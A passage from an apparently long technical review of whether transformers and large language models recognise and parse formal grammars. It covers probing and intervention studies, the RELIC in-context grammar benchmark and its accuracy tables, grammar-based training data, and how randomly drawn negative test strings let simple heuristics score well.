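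Some networks do develop stack-like attention. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that small transformers put at least 98% of one layer's attention on the correct opening bracket, consistently across random starts. A probe could also recover nesting depth and the distance between brackets. The researchers then removed the depth or distance information in some runs and cut the attention link to the opening bracket in others. They concluded that the network needed the link to match distant brackets, but that the probe's success did not show that the network relied on depth or distance. The attention map was a good guide to what the network used, but confirming this required an intervention.

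Despite this problem, probing remains very common. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, examined 140 papers on internal mechanisms. Even among these, probing and tests of behaviour were the two most frequent methods.

### Learning rules from correlations

If a network learns something like a parse tree from strings alone, it must do so from statistical patterns in those strings. Parley and colleagues worked out one way this could happen. In their task, each string is labeled with the symbol at the top of its tree, and the network has to predict the label for new strings. It never sees the rules or the rest of the tree.

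Suppose a hidden symbol P can become ab or cd, and P is more common in strings labelled X than in strings labelled Y. Then ab and cd will both be more common in X strings, by the same proportion. Because the two pairs have the same relationship to the label, an algorithm can treat them as products of one hidden symbol. It can then replace them with that symbol, group pairs of hidden symbols in the same way, and continue level by level to the top.

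Rules that produce three symbols complicate this, because ab might be a complete product of one symbol or just the start of abc. The algorithm therefore subtracts the correlations due to pairs before it groups the triples. Parley and colleagues proved that the algorithm recovers the rules if the correlations are exact and the alphabet is large enough.

The conjecture that neural networks learn this way makes precise predictions about how much data they need. In one family of grammars with little ambiguity, the number of training strings should grow with the square of the number of symbols per level, so doubling the symbols should require four times as many strings. Convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters along the whole string) and transformers both matched this prediction. For a more ambiguous family with three levels, the number of strings should grow with the fifth power,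 or 32 times as many for twice the symbols, and convolutional networks matched that too.

The usual contrast between statistics and structure is less useful here because a network can learn either rules or heuristics from the same statistics. It can use correlations in the training data to discover rules, then apply those rules to new strings. It relies on a heuristic only if it goes straight from a correlation to the answer, for example by guessing the label X whenever a string contains ab.

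Networks' dependence on statistics still limits what they can learn. Parley and colleagues cite earlier work in which learning became virtually impossible once researchers chose rules that removed the useful correlations. Parity is an extreme case of this difficulty, because knowing all but one symbol of a random string gives no information about its parity.

The evidence about mechanisms is also indirect, since another method that needed as much data would produce the same learning curves. Parley and colleagues argue that methods that do not rebuild the tree would need far more data, citing a proof for simpler grammars whose trees all have the same shape. In their own grammars, every branch of a tree has the same depth, which rules out recursive rules such as S → a S b. Predicting a label for valid strings is also easier to specify than recognition, because the network never has to establish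 that a string has no tree.

### Brackets and grammar in pretrained models

Large pretrained models learn many tasks at once, so one task may involve several competing mechanisms. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters close brackets in short lines of code. Given "print(str(str(str(123", for example, a model should produce four closing brackets, which its vocabulary includes as a single token. All seven models scored 100% when the code needed one or two brackets, but every GPT-2 model scored 0% when the code needed four.

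The researchers translated the output of each attention head directly into scores for the possible answers. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads were at least 70% accurate on only one of the four versions of the task, and a single head did so on all four. That head was almost always right, while the full model averaged 96%. In GPT-2 XL, which scored 0% on the three- and four-bracket versions, amplifying ten heads raised accuracy to about 100%. A model may therefore answer wrongly even though it has the information to answer correctly, because less reliable components outweigh the ones that have it.

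Rai and colleagues call the reliable components "sound mechanisms", but the test for soundness was narrow. Apart from a three-digit number, all the prompts in each version were identical, so a head only had to distinguish four templates, which it could do by counting how often "str" appears. Amplifying heads also doesn't show which ones a model normally relies on. In Pythia-6.9b, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%.

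How well a model appears to match brackets can also depend on the measure. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports a test with four types of brackets nested up to 16 deep. At positions where the next symbol was a closing bracket, the model's top prediction was correct 59.5% of the time. But most of its errors were opening brackets, which would have been legal at 89% of these positions. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86.0% of the time. An intervention could therefore lower the first score by making the model more likely to open new brackets, without affecting its ability to match them.

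*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) came closer to testing models on an unfamiliar grammar. Six models were given ten example sentences, half marked as valid, and asked whether another sentence was valid. Some grammars followed ordinary English, Italian or Japanese word order. Others used rules based on position, such as putting "doesn't" fifth in the sentence or reversing the word order.

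For each grammar, the researchers estimated which 1% of neurons most affected the answer. These sets overlapped much more between two ordinary grammars than between an ordinary grammar and a positional one. When the researchers replaced the activity of the neurons identified for ordinary grammars with its average value, accuracy fell mainly on ordinary grammars, though the effect was less selective in Llama 2 and the smallest model. A similar division appeared when they replaced every English word with a made-up one, so the division does not depend entirely on familiar words.

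This is good evidence that the models used partly different components for the two kinds of grammar, but not that they worked out the structure of the sentences. In all six English grammars, the last word alone was enough to separate valid sentences from invalid ones. For example, the invalid version of "a woman reads a chapter" was "a woman reads chapter a". A model could pick up that pattern from ten examples, even with made-up words. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues say they do not know how many mechanisms their sets of neurons contain or what those mechanisms do.

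### From one trained grammar to a grammar in the prompt

None of these experiments gave a pretrained model a list of rewriting rules and traced how it applied them. A network trained on one language has the rules in its weights, so a probe for a particular nonterminal can detect the same thing in every string. When the grammar is in the prompt, NT97 may produce t75 in one problem and something different in the next, so the model has to find the relevant rule in the text and apply it. A probe trained to detect NT97 under one grammar might not work under another.

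The small networks also had to answer in a single pass. Given the limits on fixed-depth transformers, a single pass of a large model is unlikely to contain a complete general-purpose parser. A model with a chain of thought can spread the work over thousands of tokens, and it may write out intermediate results that a small network keeps in its activations.

These studies' cautions about evidence apply to large language models better than their positive findings do. If 40 tiny networks trained on the same brackets can have almost unrelated attention patterns, an attention map from a much larger model is weak evidence of how it solves the task. A network trained on billions of letters from one grammar encoded information about parse trees, which shows that transformers can represent them. But a language model given a new grammar has had no such training, so the finding may not apply to it.

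A more direct test would use two prompts that differ in one grammar rule, with a string that only one of the grammars generates. Researchers could copy activity from one run into the other and check whether the answer changes. They would also need a string whose derivation does not use that rule, to check that the copied activity carries information about the rule rather than a general tendency to answer yes.

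## RELIC: accuracy when the grammar is given in the prompt

*RELIC* (Recognition of Languages In-Context) tests general-purpose language models on grammars given in the prompt. Petty and colleagues posted the first version in June 2025, and the final version appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. Both versions report the same scores. The project includes a fixed benchmark, RELIC-500, and a program that can generate new problems of any size. All the scores below come from RELIC-500.

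### Drawing the grammars

Every grammar is in Chomsky normal form, so it has only terminal rules, such as NT97 → t75, and pair rules, such as NT180 → NT47 NT121. The experimenter chooses how many terminals, nonterminals, terminal rules and pair rules to start with, and the program picks the rules at random from all possible rules. It then removes rules that can't contribute to a finished string. For example, if it picks NT8 → NT90 NT28 but no rule for NT90, it deletes NT8 → NT90 NT28 because any derivation that uses it can't be completed.

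Petty and colleagues generated about 1,000 grammars with all four numbers below 500. They kept the 200 in which the numbers were least correlated, which helps show what kind of complexity makes the task hard. Some correlation was unavoidable because every terminal needs at least one terminal rule. The correlation was 0.54 between terminals and terminal rules, 0.31 between nonterminals and pair rules, and close to zero otherwise.

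The start symbol, S, always expands into two symbols, and no symbol can expand into nothing. Every string in these languages therefore has at least two symbols, so a model can reject any one-symbol string without checking the rest of the grammar. The small DeepSeek model failed to do this when given the string t136. It found a rule that produces t136, moved on to rules that produce other symbols, and answered yes because the string seemed plausible.

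### Drawing the strings

For each grammar, the target was ten strings in the language and ten outside it at every length from 1 to 50, or 1,000 strings in total. To make a string in the language, the program starts with S and keeps replacing nonterminals, choosing with equal probability among the rules for each one.

This procedure gives little control over length. In the five-rule grammar for aⁿbⁿ, S has one rule that ends the process and another that adds an a and a b. Half the draws therefore give ab, a quarter give aabb, and only about one in 34 million gives the 50-letter string. In other grammars, derivations can grow without end. If every nonterminal except S had three pair rules and one terminal rule, eight in nine derivations would never finish.

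Petty and colleagues dealt with this by drawing more strings than they needed and keeping at most ten of each length, up to length 50. Most grammars reached over 90% of the 1,000-string target, so they have at least 400 strings in the language if all 500 outside it are present. The numbers of strings inside and outside the language still differ, and the proportion changes with length, with every string of length 1 falling outside the language.

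To make the negative examples, the program draws random strings of terminals and discards any that the grammar can generate. In the main text, Petty and colleagues say the symbols come from a unigram model, which picks each symbol independently but may favour some over others. In the appendix, they say the draw is uniform, so every symbol is equally likely. The descriptions are compatible if the unigram model gives all symbols the same probability, and the paper's first version also describes a uniform draw. The detail matters because some symbols are usually more common than others in strings the grammar generates, so a heuristic based on symbol frequencies might beat chance.

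The main text and appendix of the final version also differ on the unequal groups. The main text says the analyses rebalance them, while the appendix says the evaluations do not rebalance them at each length. Perhaps Petty and colleagues left the strings unchanged and adjusted only the averages.

The program can also make adversarial negatives by slightly editing strings from the language. Petty and colleagues did not use any in the reported experiments, because models already did badly on the easier random strings. They recommend adversarial negatives for testing stronger models.

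### The prompt and the models

The prompt explains the task, specifies that the grammar is in Chomsky normal form, and allows any reasoning strategy as long as the response ends with "Yes" or "No". The rules and the string follow. The prompt includes no solved examples, because a model could use them to learn superficial differences between strings in the language and strings outside it instead of applying the grammar. A program extracts the final answer and records "unknown" if it can't find one.

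Petty and colleagues tested eight models. Three are OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, which show any intermediate steps in their visible responses. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, trained to write a hidden chain of thought of variable length before answering. The other three are small models with public weights: the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

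The OpenAI runs took place between 14 April and 1 May 2025 and cost about $15,000. To save money and computing time, the researchers gave o3 and the three small models at most two strings of each type at each length, or up to 200 per grammar instead of 1,000. They set no token limit for the OpenAI models, but stopped the Gemma models at 4,096 tokens and the DeepSeek model at 2,048.

Some of the models could clearly do the task on easy problems. In one case, GPT-4.1 mini had to decide whether a grammar generates t30 t24 t24 t23 t4. It saw that S → NT5 NT2 splits the string in two and listed the four places where the split could fall. It then found that NT5 → NT0 NT5, used three times, covers the first four symbols:

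- NT0 produces t30, and the remaining NT5 has to cover t24 t24 t23.
- NT0 produces t24, and the remaining NT5 has to cover t24 t23.
- NT0 produces t24, and the remaining NT5 produces t23.

NT2 produces the final t4, which completes the derivation. The model ignored the rules that were irrelevant to this string and correctly answered yes.

### Reading the two scores

Petty and colleagues report balanced accuracy and macro F1. Guessing at random and labeling every string the same way both result in a balanced accuracy of about 50%, but macro F1 can distinguish between them.

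Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "yes" and one for "no". The F1 score for "yes" is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of strings in the language that get a "yes"). It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to 100 strings in a language and 100 outside it. Its recall for "yes" is 100% and its precision is 50%, which gives an F1 of 66.7. It never answers "no", so its F1 for "no" is 0, and its macro F1 is 33.3. The table shows what a model would score on equal groups if it ignored the string and answered "yes" at a fixed rate:

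| Share of "yes" answers | Balanced accuracy (%) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50.0 |
| 80% | 50 | 45.1 |
| 90% | 50 | 40.5 |
| 99% | 50 | 34.2 |
| 100% | 50 | 33.3 |

The values are the same if "yes" and "no" change places. These are the actual results on RELIC-500, with standard errors for balanced accuracy (those for macro F1 are all between 0.3 and 1.3):

| Model | Balanced accuracy (%) | Macro F1 |
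|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 ± 1.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4 ± 1.9 | 57.5 |
| o4-mini | 59.2 ± 3.5 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1 ± 3.0 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9 ± 4.5 | 48.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8 ± 2.3 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7 ± 2.1 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 47.9 ± 3.3 | 29.6 |

The three small models have balanced accuracies close to 50% and macro F1 scores close to 33, roughly what a model would get by giving every string the same answer. Two of the F1 scores are below 33.3, which can happen if a model gives no answer to some strings or if the numbers of strings inside and outside the language differ. With 400 strings in the language and 500 outside it, always answering "yes" gives a macro F1 of 30.8, and always answering "no" gives 35.7. Petty and colleagues do not make clear which proportions their F1 scores use.

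The DeepSeek model often reached its token limit. Petty and colleagues reported in the first version of the paper that this raised its overall accuracy, so the cutoffs alone don't explain its low score. Still, its result is weak evidence of how it would perform with more tokens.

Judging by the standard errors, o3, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini had balanced accuracy clearly above chance (50%). GPT-4.1 was within one standard error of chance and scored nearly ten points lower than GPT-4.1 mini. The difference between GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini is too small to rank them, especially since their order reverses on macro F1.

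The overall score of 70.4% for o3 is hard to interpret by itself. A model could get about that score by solving 41% of the problems and guessing on the rest, or by using a heuristic with 70% accuracy on all of them. The results by length and grammar size are more informative.

### Biases towards yes or no

GPT-4.1 mini and nano were much more accurate on strings in the language than on strings outside it, while GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 were more accurate on strings outside it. Petty and colleagues attribute most of this difference to each model's bias toward one answer rather than to one kind of string being harder.

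Most models tended to answer "no" to short strings. As strings got longer, GPT-4.1 mini and nano increasingly answered "yes", and at length 50 they did so almost every time. Their high accuracy on long strings in the language is therefore weak evidence that they could recognise them, since they also accepted nearly all the long strings outside it. GPT-4.1 answered "no" to most strings at every length, so its high accuracy on negative examples is equally weak evidence that it could establish that no derivation exists.

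These biases also explain how GPT-4.1 nano can have a balanced accuracy near 50% and a macro F1 well above 33. A model that mostly answers "no" to short strings and "yes" to long ones gives a mixture of answers, even if it makes little use of the grammar.

### Larger grammars and longer strings

Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pair rules, so going from 50 to 100 rules lowered accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. Some models did very well on small grammars, but as the number of pair rules approached 500, all eight were at or below chance.

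The number of pair rules had a stronger relationship with performance than the other three measures of grammar size. These are the correlations between each model's macro F1 on a grammar and the logarithm of each measure:

| Model | Terminals | Terminal rules | Nonterminals | Pair rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.12 | −0.22 | −0.37 | −0.75 |
| o4-mini | −0.20 | −0.39 | −0.60 | −0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.11 | −0.37 | −0.52 | −0.59 |
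| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.14 | −0.10 |

Performance fell for every model as the number of pair rules rose. Petty and colleagues write that the same was true for terminals, terminal rules and nonterminals, but in their results GPT-4.1 nano did slightly better on grammars with more of any of these.

More pair rules also make exact parsing slower, because CKY tries all of them at every split. The results therefore fit the idea that models attempt something like a search and fail when it gets too big, but they don't prove it, because a heuristic could also become less reliable in larger grammars. A grammar with more pair rules tends to generate a larger share of all possible strings, which may leave fewer obvious differences between strings inside and outside the language.

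Accuracy also dropped quickly as strings got longer, with the sharpest change between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. A regression by Petty and colleagues estimates both effects. It appears to express each model's results as differences from GPT-4.1 nano's. If so, for o3 and an average problem, ten times as many pair rules lower accuracy by about 26 points, and a string ten times as long lowers it by about 28. Extra length also lowers accuracy more when the grammar is large.

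On the same reading, accuracy barely changed with length for Gemma 3 1B and the DeepSeek model, and rose for Gemma 3 4B. This would be strange for a model that parses the string, but a model that gives nearly every string the same answer can get this result just because the mix of strings inside and outside the language changes with length.

The prompts, with a few hundred short rules and at most 50 symbols, take up a small part of what the models can read at once. Many tests of long prompts ask a model to retrieve one fact from a lot of irrelevant text. In *RELIC*, a model may need many of the rules, some of them repeatedly, and has to work out the order itself. Petty and colleagues conclude that models can struggle with densely connected information even when the prompt is short.

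### Whether models find the same problems hard

Some grammars were much harder than others of similar size. To see whether the same grammars were hard for every model, Petty and colleagues ranked the grammars by each model's accuracy and compared the rankings, then did the same for individual strings. They made the comparisons within groups of similar grammar size or string length, since the rankings would otherwise look similar just because models do worse on bigger problems.

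Most models agreed with one another to some extent. GPT-4.1 mini and nano agreed with each other but tended to disagree with the rest, which Petty and colleagues attribute to the two models' bias towards answering "yes".

The same explanation could account for some of the agreement among the other models. Two models that answer "no" to everything get the same strings right, even if neither has used the grammar. Both agreement and disagreement were stronger on larger grammars and longer strings, where accuracy was closer to chance. Shared biases would produce this pattern, because the answers of a model that is mostly guessing depend largely on its biases. The rankings are therefore weak evidence that particular grammars have a structure that is difficult for all models.

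### Fine-tuning and other benchmarks

A model might fail because it misunderstands the prompt rather than because it can't do the task. Petty and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the two Gemma models on problems from 100 of the grammars, using 80% of the data for training and the rest for validation. Each training example paired the usual prompt with the correct answer. They trained each model five times from different random seeds, with five passes through the data each time. Neither model improved by a statistically significant amount.

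After that much training, the models should have learned what kind of answer to give, so misinterpreted instructions are probably not the main problem. But the training examples gave only "yes" or "no" as answers, without derivations. The theory of fixed-depth transformers shows that a model that answers immediately almost certainly can't solve every such problem. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether these models could learn to parse from example derivations.

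It also doesn't show that fine-tuning is useless for recognition in general. Finlayson and colleagues trained a model about the size of the smaller Gemma model on regular expressions, and it had a high average score on new ones. Their languages were simpler and their training set covered many more of them, and either difference could matter.

Petty and colleagues also compared *RELIC* with four established benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond test knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval and IFEvalCode test whether models follow instructions. Each model's *RELIC* score was the greatest string length at which its accuracy was still reliably above its minimum, which for most models was chance. Models with higher *RELIC* scores generally scored higher on the other benchmarks too.

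This suggests that *RELIC* scores depend on more than familiarity with an odd format. But the comparison covers at most eight models, from very small ones to what was then OpenAI's best reasoning model. Models that different would rank similarly on almost any demanding test, so the correlation doesn't show that recognising strings and following ordinary instructions depend on the same ability.

### Results from newer models

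The final version of *RELIC* came out in July 2026, but its scores are for models from spring 2025. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on models released in 2026. A rerun would ideally use newly generated grammars, because RELIC-500 has been public since 2025 and its problems may be in training data.

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) ran the closest later experiment in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*. They asked models to translate between two invented languages using a grammar that describes both. Each rule has two right-hand sides, one for each language, so a rule could put the verb before the object in the first language and after it in the second. A translation counted as correct only if it matched the right answer exactly, so a model could not expect to get half right by guessing.

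GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were almost perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Accuracy fell sharply as grammars grew from 25 rules towards 10,000, and less steeply as sentences grew from 3 words to 50. Changing the word order made almost no difference, so the models could apply rules that rearrange phrases. But GPT-5 did much worse when the target language used Hebrew rather than Latin script, and very badly when the Hebrew words had vowel marks. Changing the script doesn't change the grammatical structure, so some of the errors must come from handling unfamiliar words. The most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word, inventing a word and leaving a word untranslated.

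We can't infer from these results how GPT-5 would do on *RELIC*. The translation grammars are modelled on human languages, and the larger ones get much of their size from vocabulary, while the largest *RELIC* grammars have hundreds of pair rules that can combine in unpredictable ways. Still, the drop in accuracy on large grammars suggests that the problem persisted in the next generation of models.

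Other recent tests are less closely related. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a membership test for only one fixed, very familiar language, nested brackets. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) covers tasks from several levels of the hierarchy, and o3 had the highest average accuracy, 27.8%. The study describes a "performance cliff" between context-free and context-sensitive languages, but o3's accuracy fell only from 28.6% on the harder context-free tasks to 25.0% on the context-sensitive ones.

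In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) tested a more current model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 50 kinds of problem from mathematics, formal proof, planning, formal languages and other areas. In its high-reasoning mode, the model scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on 18 of them. In its instant-answer mode, it averaged only 0.61 on those 18, and a version with about five times as many parameters averaged 0.62. On these problems, extra computation before answering therefore improved scores far more than extra size did.

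### Parsing as a training task

*RELIC* was designed as a test, but programs that generate unlimited problems and check the answers can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) introduces a collection of problem generators for this purpose, including two that use context-free grammars.

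The first, called "parsability", is a membership test in which the model also has to say whether a parsable string has exactly one parse tree or more than one. In one example, the only rules that matter are S → B and B → [ of expert ] development, where the brackets are ordinary symbols. The string "of [ expert development ]" contains all the right symbols in the wrong order, so the correct answer is "unparsable". A model that only checked which symbols appear would get this wrong.

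In the second task, "parsing", each string has exactly one parse tree, and the model has to write it out. For example, under the rules S → B, B → shake B and B → reach, the string "shake shake shake reach" has the tree (S (B shake (B shake (B shake (B reach))))). A tree is much harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer. A model trained on *RELIC*'s yes-or-no problems would earn a reward about half the time by guessing, so training could reinforce bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

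In the 2025 version, Lacombe and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 200 easy and 200 hard problems of each kind, but did not train any models. GPT-5 scored lower in the hard setting on most tasks. In the 2026 version, they added training experiments, though not with reinforcement learning. They mixed the problems into the training text of models with fewer than 100 million parameters. The models then assigned higher probability to correct answers on a separate set of reasoning problems, and became slightly better at predicting ordinary text. The best mixture was about one-third generated problems.

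The later study by Sileo and colleagues used a model with 3 billion parameters. They compared ordinary training data with a mixture in which the generated problems made up 20% of the tokens, and repeated the comparison with five random seeds:

| Benchmark | Ordinary data | With *Reasoning Core* problems |
|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension, F1) | 33.1 | 41.7 |
| LogiQA (logic questions, accuracy) | 46.8 | 47.8 |
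| ARC-Challenge (science questions, accuracy) | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, algorithmic tasks | 43.6 | 45.3 |

Only the gain on DROP is large. The training data included all 50 kinds of problem, so we can't tell from the table how much of any gain came from grammars.

Sileo and colleagues also report one reinforcement learning run with *Reasoning Core* and one with a rival collection, *Reasoning Gym*. After training, the first model scored 38.6% on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks and the second scored 23.1%. But the second run damaged the model's general knowledge, which suggests that the training was unstable. The researchers treat the difference only as an illustration. They report no gain in parsing from reinforcement learning on parsing problems.

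Petty and colleagues suggested in *RELIC* that models might benefit from training on full derivations or exhaustive searches instead of bare answers. Sileo and colleagues tried something similar, training small models to write out each operation of the Earley algorithm, another exact parser for context-free grammars. On other reasoning tasks and ordinary text, these models consistently did worse than models trained on the answers alone, even when the researchers shortened the working. However, training on a parser's steps might still make a model better at parsing.

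## How the choice of test strings creates shortcuts

Every *RELIC* score in the previous section comes from a test whose negative examples are random strings. A random string usually breaks a language's rules somewhere obvious, so a solver may be able to reject it without parsing anything. A heuristic's score therefore depends on the choice of test strings as well as on the language.

### One language, four sets of negative examples

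For example, only one of the 1,024 strings of a's and b's of length 10, aaaaabbbbb, belongs to aⁿbⁿ. The earlier check for "no b before an a", which only looks for the pair "ba", accepts that string and 10 of the 1,023 others, such as aaabbbbbbb. If the negative examples are a random sample of those 1,023, the check's balanced accuracy is about 99.5%. If they all consist of some a's followed by a different number of b's, the check accepts every one and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

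Here is how that check compares with one that only asks whether the numbers of a's and b's are equal:

| Negative examples | No "ba" | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings of length 10 | 99.5% | 87.7% |
| The valid string with one random edit | 70.9% | 100% |
| a's then b's, in unequal numbers | 50% | 100% |
| Five a's and five b's in another order | 100% | 50% |

The second row assumes that the edit is equally likely to insert, replace or delete a symbol. Any of these edits leaves unequal numbers of a's and b's, so a solver that only counts letters gets all of these strings right. A negative example that closely resembles a valid string can still be easy for some heuristics, and no single row of the table catches both heuristics.

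### Pair checks on longer strings

Checking adjacent pairs works even better on longer strings, because a long random string has more chances to contain a forbidden pair. Suppose half of all possible pairs can occur in a language's strings, and treat the pairs in a random string as independent. A random string of length 20 has 19 pairs, so it passes the check with probability (1/2)¹⁹, or about two in a million.

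The result depends heavily on how many pairs the language permits. This is the balanced accuracy of a pair check on random negatives, under the same assumption of independence:

| Share of pairs permitted | Length 5 | Length 20 | Length 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 67.2% | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 52.0% | 58.7% | 69.4% |

Van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023) found that the effect extends beyond toy examples in *MLRegTest*, a benchmark of 1,800 regular languages. For each language, they built some test sets from random strings and others from what they call the language's border, which consists of pairs of strings that differ by a single edit, with one string inside the language and the other outside. The four types of neural network they trained, including transformers, generally did worse on the border sets. The researchers call the size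 of the difference striking and warn that random test strings can make a network appear to have learned the right rule when it hasn't.

### Lengths, frequencies and easy languages

A solver can sometimes do better than chance using only a string's length. Every string in aⁿbⁿ has even length, so if the lengths of the random negatives are evenly spread from 1 to 50, a solver that rejects odd-length strings and accepts all others has a balanced accuracy of 75%.

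In *RELIC*, the numbers of valid and invalid strings also differ from length to length. Petty and colleagues defend this by arguing that length is a real property of the grammar, and that a model can justifiably use it only by working out the relevant facts from the rules. That is true of a grammar that cannot generate strings of odd length. But the mix of lengths also depends on the sampling program. If a grammar can generate many strings of length 40 but the program rarely produces them, "no" becomes the better guess at that length only because of how the strings were sampled.

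Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal total numbers of valid and invalid strings, but not for imbalances at particular lengths. Suppose the valid strings are spread evenly over lengths 11 to 50 and the invalid ones over lengths 1 to 50. A solver that accepts every string longer than 10 symbols classifies all the valid strings and 20% of the invalid ones correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 60%.

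A model can also use symbol frequencies to guess the answer. If a grammar has ten rules that produce t5 and one that produces t9, its strings will probably contain far more t5's than t9's, while strings of uniformly random symbols will contain about as many of each. Creating invalid strings by editing valid ones mostly removes this difference, because the edited strings keep nearly all the original symbols.

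A local check is enough to recognise some languages exactly. One group of languages in *MLRegTest* forbids certain short substrings and allows everything else. To recognise one, a network only has to slide a window of two, four or six symbols along the string and look for forbidden substrings, so perfect accuracy isn't evidence that it does anything more sophisticated. Van der Poel and colleagues found that networks generally did better with rules about adjacent symbols than with rules about symbols further apart. The number of states in the smallest automaton for a language was not a good predictor of difficulty, so an experimenter can't make a test hard just by choosing languages with large automata.

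At the other extreme, random strings are already a hard test for parity, because every invalid string is one edit away from a valid one and pairs of adjacent symbols give almost no information about whether a string is valid.

### Training networks to accept or reject

In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on strings labelled as valid or invalid, and tried to make the invalid strings harder to identify without designing special ones for each language. Earlier experimenters had mostly used other tasks, such as predicting every symbol that could come next or turning one string into another. Butoi and colleagues argue that the Chomsky hierarchy classifies languages by the machines that recognise them, so experiments in which networks transform strings, like those of Delétang and colleagues, are evidence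 about a hierarchy of functions that theorists understand less well.

They suggest three reasons why most researchers avoided training on labels alone. Someone has to produce the negative examples, and each label gives the network only one bit of information about what may be a long computation. The training signal also comes only from the end of the string, which makes learning harder for networks that read one symbol at a time.

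The FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition) benchmark covers 18 languages: seven regular, four context-free and seven context-sensitive. To add another, a researcher needs only a membership test and a way to draw valid strings of a chosen length. For a regular language, FLaRe's program picks a length at random from those the language allows, then takes a random path through the language's automaton. It calculates in advance how likely each step is to lead to an accepting state after exactly that many symbols, so it can produce strings of any possible length, whereas *RELIC*'s program has to draw strings and see how long they turn out to be.

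Half the negative examples are uniformly random strings. The program makes the other half by randomly inserting, replacing or deleting symbols in valid strings. About half of these strings get one edit, a quarter get two, an eighth get three, and so on. The membership test then removes any that still belong to the language.

Butoi and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs and with simple recurrent networks, which also read one symbol at a time but have a more basic memory. All had five layers and about 64,000 parameters. They trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and took a test with strings of up to 500. These are some of the best scores out of 40 training runs, in per cent:

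| Language | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs (first and last symbols match) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 01 repeated any number of times | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Two types of bracket, at most three deep | 82 | 100 | 98 |
| Majority (more 1s than 0s) | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| A string, a marker, then the string reversed | 87 | 95 | 95 |
| A string, then the string reversed | 63 | 81 | 88 |
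| A string, a marker, then the string again | 86 | 95 | 95 |
| Digits, a marker, then the digits in order | 88 | 96 | 83 |

Across all 18 languages, the transformer was the sole top scorer only on binary multiplication, and by a tiny margin. No network perfectly recognised any language except majority and some of the regular languages. However, transformers learned even pairs more reliably on average. When the researchers chose networks using only short strings, transformers averaged 99%, LSTMs 83% and simple recurrent networks 60%.

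In some runs, Butoi and colleagues also trained the networks to predict the next symbol, or all the legal next symbols, in valid strings. This sometimes helped a lot, but not consistently, and training on labels alone most often gave the best results.

The sampling method can change how difficult a language is. Consider "01 repeated any number of times" at length 10. Only one string is valid, and if every possible string is equally likely, a string has on average only 0.02 single-symbol changes that alter the answer. If half the test strings are valid, the average is at least 5, because any change to a valid string makes it invalid. By Hahn and Rofin's argument about sensitivity, that should make the language much harder for transformers. Butoi and colleagues found that the transformer had the most trouble with invalid strings only one or two edits from a valid one, both for this language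 and for nested brackets, even though it had trained on many such strings.

### Scores that a format check could explain

FLaRe's random negatives still allow shortcuts. In the Cycle Navigation language, a valid string lists moves around a ring of five positions and ends with a digit for the final position. About five-eighths of the symbols in a random string are digits, whereas a valid string has exactly one. The best network of each of the three types scored 93.4%, and Butoi and colleagues found that these networks performed poorly on strings that had the right format but the wrong digit.

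A rough calculation from the sampling procedure gives almost the same figure, about 93%, for a solver that accepts every string with the right format and never works out the position.

Butoi and colleagues tried larger networks, more training data and more edited strings, but none of these solved the problem, so easy negatives in the training data may not be the whole explanation. Delétang and colleagues had trained simple recurrent networks and LSTMs to output the final position, and the networks did so perfectly. Butoi and colleagues suggest that recognition is harder because the network also has to check the format.

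A similar calculation works for languages in which a marker separates two halves, so that a valid string has exactly one marker and an odd number of symbols. Two-thirds of single edits are insertions or deletions, which make the length even. The rest are replacements, half of which create a second marker. A check of both marker and length therefore accepts only about one in six strings with one edit, and about one in five of all edited strings. Edited strings make up a quarter of the test, so the check misclassifies about 5% of the test strings.

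| Check | Calculated score | Best scores for reversing / repeating a string |
|---|---|---|
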